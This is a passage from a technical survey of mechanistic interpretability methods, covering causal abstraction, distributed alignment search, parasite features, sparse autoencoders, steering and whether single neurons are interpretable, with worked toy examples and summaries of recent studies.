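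The penalty reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, and Grant and colleagues say it can't guarantee that there are no hidden pathways. The penalty also requires natural examples with the right combination of values, which were so rare in the language-model experiment that the researchers had to generate them.

One suggested check for other kinds of patching is to estimate which part of the patched activation is unnatural by comparing it with nearby natural ones, add that part to the activations of many ordinary runs, and see whether the output changes. If it does, the patch may have worked through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. If it doesn't, the unnatural part is probably harmless in the contexts tested, though no one can test every context.

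## Testing a hypothesis about the model's algorithm

Patching can show that part of a network affects the output without showing what that part computes. To find out what it computes, an investigator can write down an algorithm that the network might be using, make corresponding changes to the algorithm and the network, and compare their outputs. If the outputs always match, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network, meaning a simpler causal model that correctly predicts how the network responds to interventions.

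Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers already know every low-level causal fact about a network, because they can read all its weights and activations. But people can't understand a model's behaviour from millions of numbers. Scientists who study the weather or an economy deal with a similar problem by grouping many small variables into a few larger ones.

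### Swapping one step of a calculation

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and the hypothesis is that it computes a + b first and then adds c. The test needs two inputs, a *base* of (1, 2, 3), which adds up to 6, and a *source* of (4, 5, 6), which adds up to 15. The investigator runs the hypothesized algorithm on the base but replaces a + b with its value from the source, which is 9, so the answer becomes 9 + 3 = 12.

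The investigator then makes the same swap in the network by patching the part that supposedly holds a + b with its activation from the source run. This use of activation patching is called an *interchange intervention*. The hypothesis passes this test if the network also answers 12.

Neither input normally gives 12, so the result is informative, but one pair of inputs isn't enough to identify what the part holds:

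| What the swapped part holds | Answer with source (4, 5, 6) | Answer with source (4, 5, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| a | 9 | 9 |
| a + b | 12 | 12 |
| b + c | 12 | 13 |
| The whole sum | 15 | 16 |

With the first source, the output would also be 12 if the part held b + c, because 1 + 11 = 12. Changing the source's last number to 7 distinguishes the two possibilities.

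Investigators therefore test many pairs and report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of pairs for which the network and the algorithm agree after the swap:

accuracy = (number of pairs where N(b ← s) = A(b ← s)) / (number of pairs tested)

Here N(b ← s) is the network's answer to base b after the swap from source s, and A(b ← s) is the algorithm's answer after the matching swap. A score of 100% means the two agree on every tested pair. Low scores need to be compared with a baseline, because if half the swaps shouldn't change the answer, swapping a part that has no effect on the answer scores 50%, provided the network answers the base inputs correctly.

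*Causal scrubbing* is another test, which makes changes that should not matter if the hypothesis is right. If a part holds only a + b, its activation from a run on (0, 3, 8) should work equally well in a run on (1, 2, 3), because a + b is 3 in both. Parts that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant can take their activations from any input. The investigator makes all these replacements together, using randomly chosen inputs, and measures how much the network's performance falls. A large fall means that the network uses something the hypothesis left out. A small fall is weaker evidence, partly because vaguer hypotheses pass more easily. For example, the claim that the part holds both a and b would also pass, since it allows swaps only between inputs that share both numbers. Geiger and colleagues use causal abstraction as a common framework for describing scrubbing, activation patching and several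 other methods.

### Distributed alignment search

In practice, nobody knows in advance which part of the network holds a + b, and the information may be distributed over several neurons that also carry other information. Suppose the adding network has a layer with two neurons:

h₁ = 0.8(a + b) − 0.6c

h₂ = 0.6(a + b) + 0.8c

The network's answer is 0.2h₁ + 1.4h₂, which equals a + b + c. The combination 0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂ equals a + b exactly, and −0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ equals c. The activations are (0.6, 4.2) for the base and (3.6, 10.2) for the first source. If the investigator replaces the base's value of a + b with the source's and keeps the base's value of c, the activations become (5.4, 7.8) and the answer is 12. Swapping h₁ alone gives 6.6, and swapping h₂ alone gives 14.4, so these single swaps would wrongly suggest that the layer doesn't contain a + b.

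The function that turns h₁ and h₂ into these two combinations is an *alignment map*. It specifies which part of the network's activations stands for which variable of the algorithm. *Distributed alignment search* finds such a map by training:

1. Choose an algorithm, one of its variables, a layer of the network, and the number k of dimensions to swap.
2. Draw many pairs of base and source inputs, and use the algorithm to calculate the correct answer y* after each swap.
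3. Start with a random alignment map φ and apply it to the layer's activations in both runs.
4. Replace the first k coordinates of the base with those of the source, reverse the map, and let the network finish its run.
5. Adjust φ to make y* more probable, leaving the network's own weights unchanged.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, then measure interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs.

The training minimises

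L = −Σ log p(y* | b, s, φ)

where the sum runs over the training pairs and p is the probability that the network gives the algorithm's answer after the swap.

The type of map expresses an assumption about how the network stores information. Leaving the activations as they are assumes that each variable has its own neurons. The usual choice is a rotation, which assumes that each variable has its own set of directions. The swap then changes the base activation h_b only along those directions:

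h_new = h_b + RRᵀ(h_s − h_b)

where h_s is the source activation and the columns of R are k directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. More flexible maps can stretch the activations or bend them.

The risk with this method is that training may find a change that makes the network give the algorithm's answers even if the network doesn't normally work that way. The most convincing studies therefore also test predictions that the map wasn't trained to satisfy.

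### How Llama adds months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how the language model Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model's activations for the names of the months form a circle, so it might find the answer by moving six steps around that circle. Alternatively, it might add 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers to get 14, then convert 14 to February.

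The researchers ran distributed alignment search separately on questions about months, weekdays and hours, and on plain addition. For the three calendar and clock tasks, they could swap either input (the starting point or the number of steps) with over 95% accuracy just before the MLP in layer 18. Just after the MLP, accuracy for swapping the starting month fell by about 80 points, while accuracy for swapping the answer reached 100%. The model therefore seems to combine the two inputs at this layer. Probes did not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

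This suggests where the model combines the inputs, but not whether it adds ordinary numbers. To test that, Feucht and colleagues patched activations from one task into another:

- Patching from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months should make the model answer "February". Patches from addition gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in all three tasks. For months, this was about as often as the model answers correctly without a patch.
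- Patching from the question about August into an addition problem should make the model answer 14. The patches from months gave the predicted sum over 60% of the time and never produced a month. This figure includes answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114.

The second result is strong evidence against the circle hypothesis. Two months and fourteen months after January are both March, so a model that moved around a circle of 12 would end at the same point for both. But Llama's patched activations gave 3 for the first and 15 for the second. Even when the model answered a months question wrongly, as with "twenty months after October", the patch produced the correct sum (here 30) in 63% of cases. In these cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

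Feucht and colleagues also identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer's MLP, that write to the directions their search had found for the sum. Setting all 28 to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the others in the MLP to zero reduced it only to 86%. Different groups of these 28 neurons respond to the sum in cycles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. In the question "What time is four hours after 18:00?", the group with a cycle of 5 represents the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. Two neurons track whether the sum is odd or even, and without them the model shifts some probability to neighbouring wrong answers.

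The evidence is less complete for other parts of the explanation. Changing these cycles steered the model only when the researchers made the signal ten times its normal size, so the cycles may not fully control the later layers. The researchers also did not study how the model turns 14 into February, or test the mechanism in other models. But they tested the main claim in different ways, by patching between tasks and by removing neurons, so it doesn't depend on one high accuracy score.

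### Subspace illusions

A swap can also succeed by using a direction that is normally inactive. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov and others, 2024) called this an *interpretability illusion*. Suppose a layer has two numbers. The first is −1 for the base and +1 for the source, but nothing later in the network uses it. Changing the second would change the answer, but it is 0 for every real input.

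Swapping either number alone doesn't change the answer, because the first has no effect on it and the second is the same in both runs. But suppose the search picks the diagonal direction halfway between the two numbers' axes. The source differs from the base by (2, 0), and the part of this difference along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding it to the base activation, (−1, 0), gives (0, 1). The second number is now 1, a value no real input produces, and this changes the answer. An investigator might conclude that the network stores the variable along the diagonal, although its normal computation uses neither number to distinguish the inputs.

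Wu and others (2024) replied that a swap can involve directions that don't affect the network's output and still be correct. In the adding network, a correct swap raises a + b by 6 and leaves c unchanged. This is the same as raising a + b and c by 3 each, then raising a + b by another 3 and lowering c by 3. The second change leaves the total the same, so half of this correct swap has no effect on the output, even though a + b is one of the layer's variables.

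This is a good answer to the claim that every such swap is an illusion, but it doesn't show that any particular swap is genuine. In the two-number example, the swap is suspect because it relies on a value the network never normally uses. An investigator can check for this by splitting the patched direction into the part that affects the output and the part that doesn't, then testing whether the first part varies across real inputs.

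### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Rotations can find only variables that a network stores along straight directions. If it stores them in a more complicated way, the investigator needs a more flexible map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map's flexibility, any algorithm is a causal abstraction of any network, given five assumptions:

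- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer, so no information about the input disappears.
- For every layer and every possible answer, some activation would make the network give that answer.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
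- The network gives the correct answers when nobody intervenes.

The proof relies on each input producing unique activations. After a swap, the spare neurons still identify the base input, and the swapped neurons carry the source input's value of the variable. Together they determine the algorithm's answer. This mixture usually matches no real input, so the alignment map can carry out the algorithm in place of the network by turning the mixture into any activation that makes the network give that answer.

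A linear map can't do this because it doesn't allow a separate choice for each mixture. In a layer with d neurons, fixing the map's output for d linearly independent activations determines its output for every other activation. The proof requires an unlimited number of separate choices, so it doesn't apply to linear maps, including rotations. Linear maps can still give misleading results for other reasons.

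Sutter and colleagues tested whether training finds such maps in practice. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and the task of completing a sentence with the right name, as in the sentence about Mary and John. Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. With a flexible, non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy was 100% even for untrained models with random weights.

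The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect accuracy throughout training. Accuracy with a linear map rose roughly in line with the model's performance. This makes the linear map look more trustworthy, but its accuracy was sometimes higher than the model's, so it too may have learned part of the task.

In the main experiments, the training and test sentences were different but could contain the same names. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names for training and testing, the flexible map no longer worked on the random model. On the trained model, it was still perfectly accurate, and a linear map also did reasonably well. The maps for the random model had apparently learned something about particular names, while those for the trained model relied on something more general.

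The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find the map. In another experiment, a small network received two pairs of vectors and had to decide whether the vectors were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. The researchers tested the hypothesis that the network copies the first vector for later use. When they trained the map on 1,280,000 examples, its accuracy never rose above 55%, even on those examples. With only 1,000, its accuracy on the training examples exceeded 99%, presumably because the map could memorise so few.

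The dilemma in the paper's title is that a linear map may miss variables that the network uses, while a sufficiently flexible map can find variables that the network doesn't use. Researchers had the same argument about probes, because a complex probe can learn to compute a concept that the network never computed. They tried several ways to balance a probe's accuracy against its complexity but didn't agree on one. Choosing a map therefore requires an outside assumption about how networks encode concepts.

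### Parasite features

Limiting the map to linear functions only partly solves the problem. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that a linear map can join two unrelated directions in a network, so that a change in one appears to control the other. They call the result a *parasite feature*.

The main example is a deliberately absurd grammar rule in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. A competent language model continues both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is", but it may have one direction that detects the subject's gender and another that sets the verb's number.

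A linear map can mix gender and verb number. Suppose g is −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, and n is −1 for a singular verb and +1 for a plural one. If the investigator replaces the man's value of g with the woman's and keeps n fixed, the verb stays singular, as it should. But a linear map can also use g and n − g as coordinates. For the man, g = −1 and n = −1, so n − g = 0. Swapping in the woman's value of g while keeping n − g at 0 makes n equal to +1, so the verb becomes plural. Gender appears to control the verb only because the swap holds n − g fixed instead of n.

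Sutter and colleagues proved that a linear map can always do this if one direction separates the inputs into two groups, another direction controls the output, and each group is compact enough that swaps within it don't change the answer. The two directions need not be related.

Rotations are less flexible because their coordinates must be at right angles, which g and n − g are not, but they can also produce parasite features if the two groups are far enough apart. In the example, swapping along the diagonal moves n only from −1 to 0, the border between singular and plural. If g were −3 for a man and +3 for a woman, the same swap would move n to 2 and make the verb plural.

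The researchers also looked for parasite features in real language models. Their map was a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of two coordinates, so it was only slightly more flexible than a plain rotation. In Pythia-1b, it made gender control the verb much more consistently across layers than a plain rotation did. In Qwen2-1.5b, the best swap with this map multiplied the probability of the targeted verb form relative to the other form by about 17, compared with about 8 for a plain rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the increase was about 12 times with this map and 13 with a plain rotation, so the plain rotation did just as well at finding a connection between gender and the verb that shouldn't exist.

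The second experiment concerned a hypothesis that researchers had taken seriously. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units column to the tens. If Llama-3.1-8B has a variable for this carry, swapping in its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map made these swaps work well. Three further checks suggest that it had found a parasite feature:

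- Using the same signal for the carry, the researchers trained maps to change the answer by other amounts. For every amount from 1 to 9, accuracy was at least 96.6%, although no sensible method of addition uses the carry to change a total by 7.
- They removed the two dimensions that the map had found. The model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after they removed two random dimensions.
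- They moved activations to many points in the two-dimensional space and recorded the answers. The direction that separated inputs with and without a carry was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. For the normal agreement between singular or plural subjects and their verbs, the inputs already lay in the regions that gave their own answers.

The first check is the most damaging because it shows that the method would have succeeded whether or not the model had a carry variable. The second is less conclusive because the rest of the network might compensate for the loss. None of the checks rules out a carry variable, and Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that one could exist in a non-linear form. Work by Feucht and colleagues on the same model offers one possible reason the model might not need a carry variable. If groups of neurons track the whole sum in several cycles at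 once, the model may never have to add digit by digit.

Makelov's example of an illusion combines a direction that has no effect on the output with one that is inactive for all real inputs. In a parasite feature, the network may regularly use both directions, but for different purposes. The patched activation can therefore resemble one that the network produces for other inputs, so a search for unnatural activations may not detect the problem. Sutter and colleagues treat Makelov's illusions as a special case of parasite features.

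One weakness of their account is that it doesn't define exactly when two directions are "causally independent". They suggest that directions are independent if they represent unrelated concepts or don't interact in the network's computation. This works for gender and verb number, but it is harder to apply to a carry and a change of ten, which belong together in ordinary arithmetic. In such cases, we have to use experiments like these three to decide whether the directions are independent.

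### Evidence beyond the accuracy score

A high interchange intervention accuracy shows that some way of changing a layer's activations makes the network answer as the algorithm predicts on the tested inputs. It doesn't show that the network normally uses that algorithm, or that no other algorithm would fit equally well. Additional evidence can rule out some alternatives, but each kind has limits.

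| Additional evidence | What it helps to rule out | Its limits |
|---|---|---|
| The result holds with a simple map, such as a rotation | A map that carries out the algorithm itself | Rotations can also join unrelated directions |
| The result holds for new names, words or tasks | A map that has memorised its training examples | Some parasite features also work on new words |
| The same search fails on an untrained network | Success that comes from the map alone | A parasite feature may use directions that only a trained network has |
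| The same search fails for an algorithm that is clearly false | A map flexible enough to fit almost anything | A success doesn't prove that the original hypothesis is false |
| Removing the part harms performance | A part that the network doesn't need | Other parts may compensate for the loss |

Testing on new words is less conclusive than the experiments with random models suggest. In another test of Llama-3.1-8B, Sutter and colleagues trained a map to make the topic of a sentence control its sentiment. Swapping the topic from "breakfast" to "concert", or the reverse, should not affect whether "impressive and rewarding" is praise. With the trained map, such swaps made the targeted sentiment on average 37 times more likely relative to the other, even though none of the nouns or adjectives in the test had appeared in training.

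Testing a clearly false algorithm is especially useful for linear maps, and it takes little extra work because only the target answers change, not the data or training procedure. Someone who claims to have found a variable for the carry could first check whether the same method also finds a variable that adds 7. A good second test is to remove the supposed variable and measure how much accuracy falls. In Llama, removing the 28 addition neurons reduced accuracy by 71 points, while removing the supposed carry variable reduced it by 0.3.

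## Assumptions about how networks encode concepts

Researchers who looked for a carry variable in Llama first had to decide what a stored carry would look like. Decisions of this kind are mechanistic priors, and three of them underlie most work on the concepts inside networks:

- *Linearity*: the network represents each concept as a direction in its activation space and combines concepts by adding their directions.
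- *Sparsity*: only a few of the many possible concepts are active for any one input.
- *Independent mechanisms*: one part of the computation can change while the other parts go on working as before.

### Why the activations are not enough

Suppose a layer of the pneumonia classifier holds two numbers, L for the lung patch and M for the hospital marker, each 1 or 0. The score is still S = 0.1 + 0.5L + 0.3M. An investigator who doesn't know this describes the layer with two features, p = L + M and q = M.

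This description loses nothing, because L = p − q and M = q. The second feature also equals the marker on every image, so anyone who looked at the images that activate it would call it the marker feature. But in terms of p and q, the score is

S = 0.1 + 0.5p − 0.2q

Raising q by 1 with p fixed lowers the score by 0.2, but adding the marker to an image raises it by 0.3. The first effect has the wrong sign because p can stay fixed only if L falls as M rises. Gender seemed to control the verb for the same reason.

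The problem is general. If an investigator reconstructs activations h from features f and a *dictionary* D, which lists one direction per feature, then for any invertible matrix R

h = Df = (DR⁻¹)(Rf)

The remixed features Rf reconstruct the activations exactly as well as f does, so more data or a smaller reconstruction error cannot distinguish them. Joshi and colleagues cite proofs that no method can recover the underlying variables from unlabelled observations without additional structure. Unrestricted alignment maps are an extreme case of the same problem, because they can fit any algorithm to a network.

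### What each prior rules out

The linearity assumption rules out encodings in which a direction's meaning depends on the rest of the activation. The main evidence for it is that linear probes and patches along fixed directions often work in practice. However, some concepts seem to need more than one direction, which counts against the assumption. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites a group of features in GPT-2 that together arrange the weekdays in a cycle.

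A July 2024 post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread argues that such cycles matter less than they seem to. It distinguishes the claim that every feature is one-dimensional from the claim that features behave linearly, and treats linearity as more fundamental. Most methods could be adapted to features with several dimensions, but would need rebuilding if features did not behave linearly.

Sparsity rules out codes in which most features are active most of the time. This assumption is plausible for language, where most concepts come up rarely, but less plausible for chess, where a useful concept such as a knight fork (one knight attacking two pieces) need not be rare. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) use this contrast in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* to explain why results from board games may not carry over to text.

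Independence of mechanisms is the assumption that a network does not reorganise itself when an investigator changes one part. Llama's addition neurons support this assumption, because addition depends on them far more than on the rest of their layer's MLP. Self-repair, in which one part of a network compensates for the loss of another, is evidence against it, and GPT-2's backup head is an example.

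Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, call one version of this prior *pathway exclusivity*, the assumption that a patch does not switch on circuits that are normally dormant. They checked ten well-known interpretability papers and found that none had a section stating such assumptions, although six discussed them in part. A second audit of 30 papers also found no such section, but it adds little evidence because its coders saw barely more than titles and abstracts.

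### How sparse autoencoders use sparsity

A sparse autoencoder turns the sparsity prior into a training objective. It computes features from an activation h and then rebuilds the activation from them:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The W's and b's are learned numbers, and σ sets many of the features to zero and leaves none negative. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary. There are usually many more features than numbers in the activation, so the network has many ways to rebuild each one. Training minimises

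‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·S(f)

where S(f) is larger when more features are active or their values are higher, and λ sets how much sparsity counts against accuracy. Some versions instead keep only the k largest features. Researchers then collect the texts that activate each feature most strongly and have a person or a language model describe what they share.

In the X-ray example, the sparsity term breaks the tie in favour of L and M. When half the images come from each hospital, 30% show only the marker, 20% show the marker and a patch, 5% show only a patch, and 45% show neither. An average of 0.75 features are active per image with L and M, compared with 1.05 with p and q.

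However, a dictionary with room for a third feature could have one for "marker only", one for "patch only" and one for "both", with an average of 0.55 active. This dictionary reconstructs the activations perfectly and is sparser than the true one. An investigator who deleted the "marker only" feature to test whether the classifier relies on the marker would leave the marker in place on every image from an ill patient.

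### Three tests of sparse autoencoders

Heap and colleagues asked whether the usual quality measures differ between trained and untrained networks. They trained sparse autoencoders on the *residual stream* of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The residual stream is the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as there were numbers in the activation, with 32 features active at a time, and was trained on 100 million *tokens* (words or pieces of words).

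The researchers compared five versions of each model:

- The normal trained model.
- A model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size.
- The same, but with the trained input and output word tables left in place.
- The model as it was before training began.
- A control in which each token became fresh random noise every time it appeared.

Llama-3.1-70B described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge whether highlighted tokens in new examples activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. The trained and randomised scores differed more in the smallest models, and an earlier study of one-layer models also found that such scores separated trained from random networks.

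In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens than those in earlier layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while features in the random models responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. Heap and colleagues suggest that text is already sparse and that a random network largely preserves this sparsity. If so, the autoencoder may describe the random network correctly, and a good description score shows only that a feature is easy to describe.

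Leask and colleagues tested whether autoencoders of different sizes find the same features. They trained eight on one layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, and used two of different sizes for Gemma 2 2B. They then added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If adding a feature improved reconstruction, it carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If reconstruction got worse, the two dictionaries overlapped, and the researchers swapped the overlapping features instead. According to Lin and Liu, about a third of the larger dictionary's features were absent from the smaller one.

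A small dictionary could miss a third of the real features simply because it has no room for them, so Lin and Liu go too far when they conclude from this result that the choice of features is arbitrary. In a second experiment with a more damaging result, Leask and colleagues trained another sparse autoencoder on the dictionary itself and found that many features of the large dictionary break down into simpler ones. For example, a feature for Einstein splits into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

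The sparsity term favours dictionary features that combine concepts. If a network represents three colours and three shapes with six features, a blue square activates two of them. A dictionary with nine features, one for each coloured shape, needs only one active feature for the same square. Leask and colleagues conclude that the right dictionary size depends on the task and advise trying several.

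The third test is whether the features make better probes. If they match the network's own concepts, probes that use them should do better than ordinary probes when the data are poor or unfamiliar. Kantamneni and others compared the two in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), using training data that were scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled, and test data that differed in kind from the training data. They found no consistent advantage for probes on the features. Splitting may be one reason the features don't help more with unfamiliar data. Earlier researchers had seen a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded characters. A probe trained mostly on examples with letters would rely on the letter feature and could miss the others.

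### Pairs in which few concepts change

Paired data can supply some of the missing structure. *Sparse shift autoencoders*, which Joshi, Dittadi and others introduced in 2025, learn from differences between the activations for two related inputs. The investigator doesn't have to know which concepts changed, or how many, but the set of pairs must be varied enough. The method is guaranteed to recover the concepts that vary, up to their order and scale, but someone still has to name the concept that each direction represents.

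In the X-ray layer, two inputs that differ only in the marker have activations that differ by (0, 1), and two that differ only in the patch have activations that differ by (1, 0). Each pair changes only one of the features L and M, but the marker pair changes both p and q, so a search for sparse changes selects L and M.

If every pair compares a healthy patient at the smaller hospital with an ill one at the larger hospital, the difference is always (1, 1), and no analysis of these pairs can separate the marker from the patch. Joshi and colleagues similarly warn that if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, the learned feature will be a mixture of the two.

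Deliberate edits can provide better pairs. Erasing the marker from an image changes only one concept, and so did most of the crowdworkers' edits to restaurant reviews. Counterfactual CVs are less suitable if changing the applicant's gender can also change their degree, because some pairs then differ in both.

### Concepts that need several dimensions

The guarantee for sparse shift autoencoders covers concepts that occupy one direction each. Other methods recover *blocks*, groups of coordinates that together represent a concept. One recent method found visual concepts that typically have two to four dimensions. Two separately trained networks may have the same block but use different coordinates inside it. For example, if both networks represent weekdays as positions on a circle, the second network's axes might be the first's turned by 30 degrees.

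In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) work out when an intervention keeps its meaning despite this. They assume that each block stands for one variable of a higher-level causal model and that the investigator sets whole blocks. They prove that any reversible change of coordinates within blocks, followed by any compatible reordering of the coordinates, preserves every such causal model. Any other transformation breaks at least one. In the weekday example, setting both coordinates to "Tuesday" has a definite meaning in either network, but setting only the first coordinate does not.

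Their example of a harmful transformation has two blocks, x₁ and x₂, each holding one binary number. The transformation replaces x₁ with y₁, which is 1 if exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is 1, and keeps y₂ = x₂. Setting x₁ to 0 then means copying y₂ into y₁. This isn't an intervention in the usual sense, because the value given to y₁ depends on y₂.

Zaghw and colleagues also ran a small test on artificial data generated from two pairs of numbers. They trained eleven autoencoders with two blocks each and kept the five that reconstructed the data accurately enough. They changed one concept by editing a block in the first autoencoder, then translated the edit into the other four. The outputs had errors of at most 0.012 of the data's variance, compared with about 0.008 for ordinary reconstruction.

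The test favoured the method. The autoencoders had the same additive structure as the data, the researchers used known concept values to match blocks to concepts, and six of the eleven networks were dropped. The theorem also takes the blocks as given, so it shows how to use them safely but not how to find them.

### What steering shows

Investigators often support their interpretation of a feature by *steering*: they add a multiple of its direction to the activations and watch the behaviour change. If the network's tendency to refuse a request depends on w · h, adding α times a direction v changes it by

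α(w · v)

Any direction that is not exactly at right angles to w will therefore change refusal if α is large enough.

Suppose an activation has two numbers. The model refuses when the first is high, while the second records the language of the prompt and doesn't affect refusal. Adding 5 × (0.6, 0.8) to the activation raises the first number by 3 and the second by 4. The model now refuses more often, so the direction (0.6, 0.8) can control refusal, even though the model computes refusal from the first number alone. Raising the second number might also alter other behaviour.

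Lin and Liu describe a case from Makelov and others in which patching the direction that seemed to represent a feature had the expected effect, but so did activating a direction at right angles to it in the same subspace. At least one of the two must control the behaviour without being the direction the researchers were looking for. Joshi and colleagues cite the opposite failure, in which a linear probe was highly accurate but steering along its direction did not reliably change the behaviour.

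Successfully steering a model along a direction is enough if the goal is only to control its behaviour. A claim that the model uses the direction in its own computation needs more evidence. Ordinary inputs that lead to different behaviour should also produce activations that differ along the direction. Shifting activations along it by a typical amount should change the behaviour, and an equal shift in a random direction should have much less effect. Removing the direction during ordinary runs should weaken the behaviour, unless a backup mechanism compensates.

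### Whether single neurons are enough

Researchers turned to learned dictionaries because single neurons seemed too hard to interpret. Many were *polysemantic*, meaning they responded to several unrelated things. The main explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes an early attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. Only 5,203 of the explanations captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity.

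Neurons have one advantage over learned features. A network applies its non-linear step to each neuron separately, so applying the step to mixtures of neurons instead changes the computation. For example, if the step replaces negative numbers with 0, it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the two numbers by 45 degrees, applying the step and rotating back gives (1, −1). The residual stream has no such step of its own, so it doesn't favor any set of axes as strongly. Neurons are therefore natural units of computation, but people may still be unable to understand them.

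*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that people can mostly interpret individual neurons. Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, had helped establish the older, opposing view by studying the image network InceptionV1, whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. After changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes the earlier difficulty to design flaws and weak tools. One well-known neuron responded to both cats and cars, and Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

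Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron *poles* in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. Many neurons that appear to mix jobs seem to have extended one job step by step during training. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how strong an activation must be to count and on what counts as one job. The second choice matters a lot, because a lenient enough judge could find a link between almost any two uses.

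Experiments that change the neurons are better evidence than such labels. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do, and had used the neurons to trace causal circuits. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a *mixture-of-experts* model, which has many small MLPs called experts and sends each token to a few of them. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts, the model's *loss*, a measure of its prediction errors, rose by only 2.9%.

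Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents describe each neuron. A second model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage, and was right 95% of the time. This test was easy because the alternative was random text. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from its description. This reversed 73% of the recoverable damage, so the descriptions capture much of what the neurons contribute. The researchers accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

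In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the output instead of what makes it fire. They tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off and moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of these represented concepts related to the fact.

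The words "at once" make the 1% figure weaker than it sounds. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John. Its output is simple, but the two uses share only the name. The measurement also depends on the *J-lens*, a tool that reads concepts from a model's intermediate layers. A month earlier, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) reported in *Circuits Updates* that noise corrupts some of the averages the tool relies on, and offered an improved version.

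A companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), found that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The steering result shows that neurons are useful controls, but it is weaker evidence that the model itself uses them for the same purpose.

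Critics have attacked both the evidence and its importance. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. It also cites an estimate by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how top models work. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be true, since someone could label most of a machine's parts without knowing how they work together.

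*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), the most detailed criticism so far, measures how many neurons 23 open models must keep for each token if the loss may rise by 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The 8% figure for Goodfire's model also leaves out an expert that is always active. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule.

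Nobody can read 286,000 neurons for every token, so sparsity of this kind doesn't make a whole model understandable. This is less of a problem for narrow questions, because an investigator who studies one behaviour can ignore most neurons. Llama's addition, for example, depended mainly on 28 neurons in one layer.

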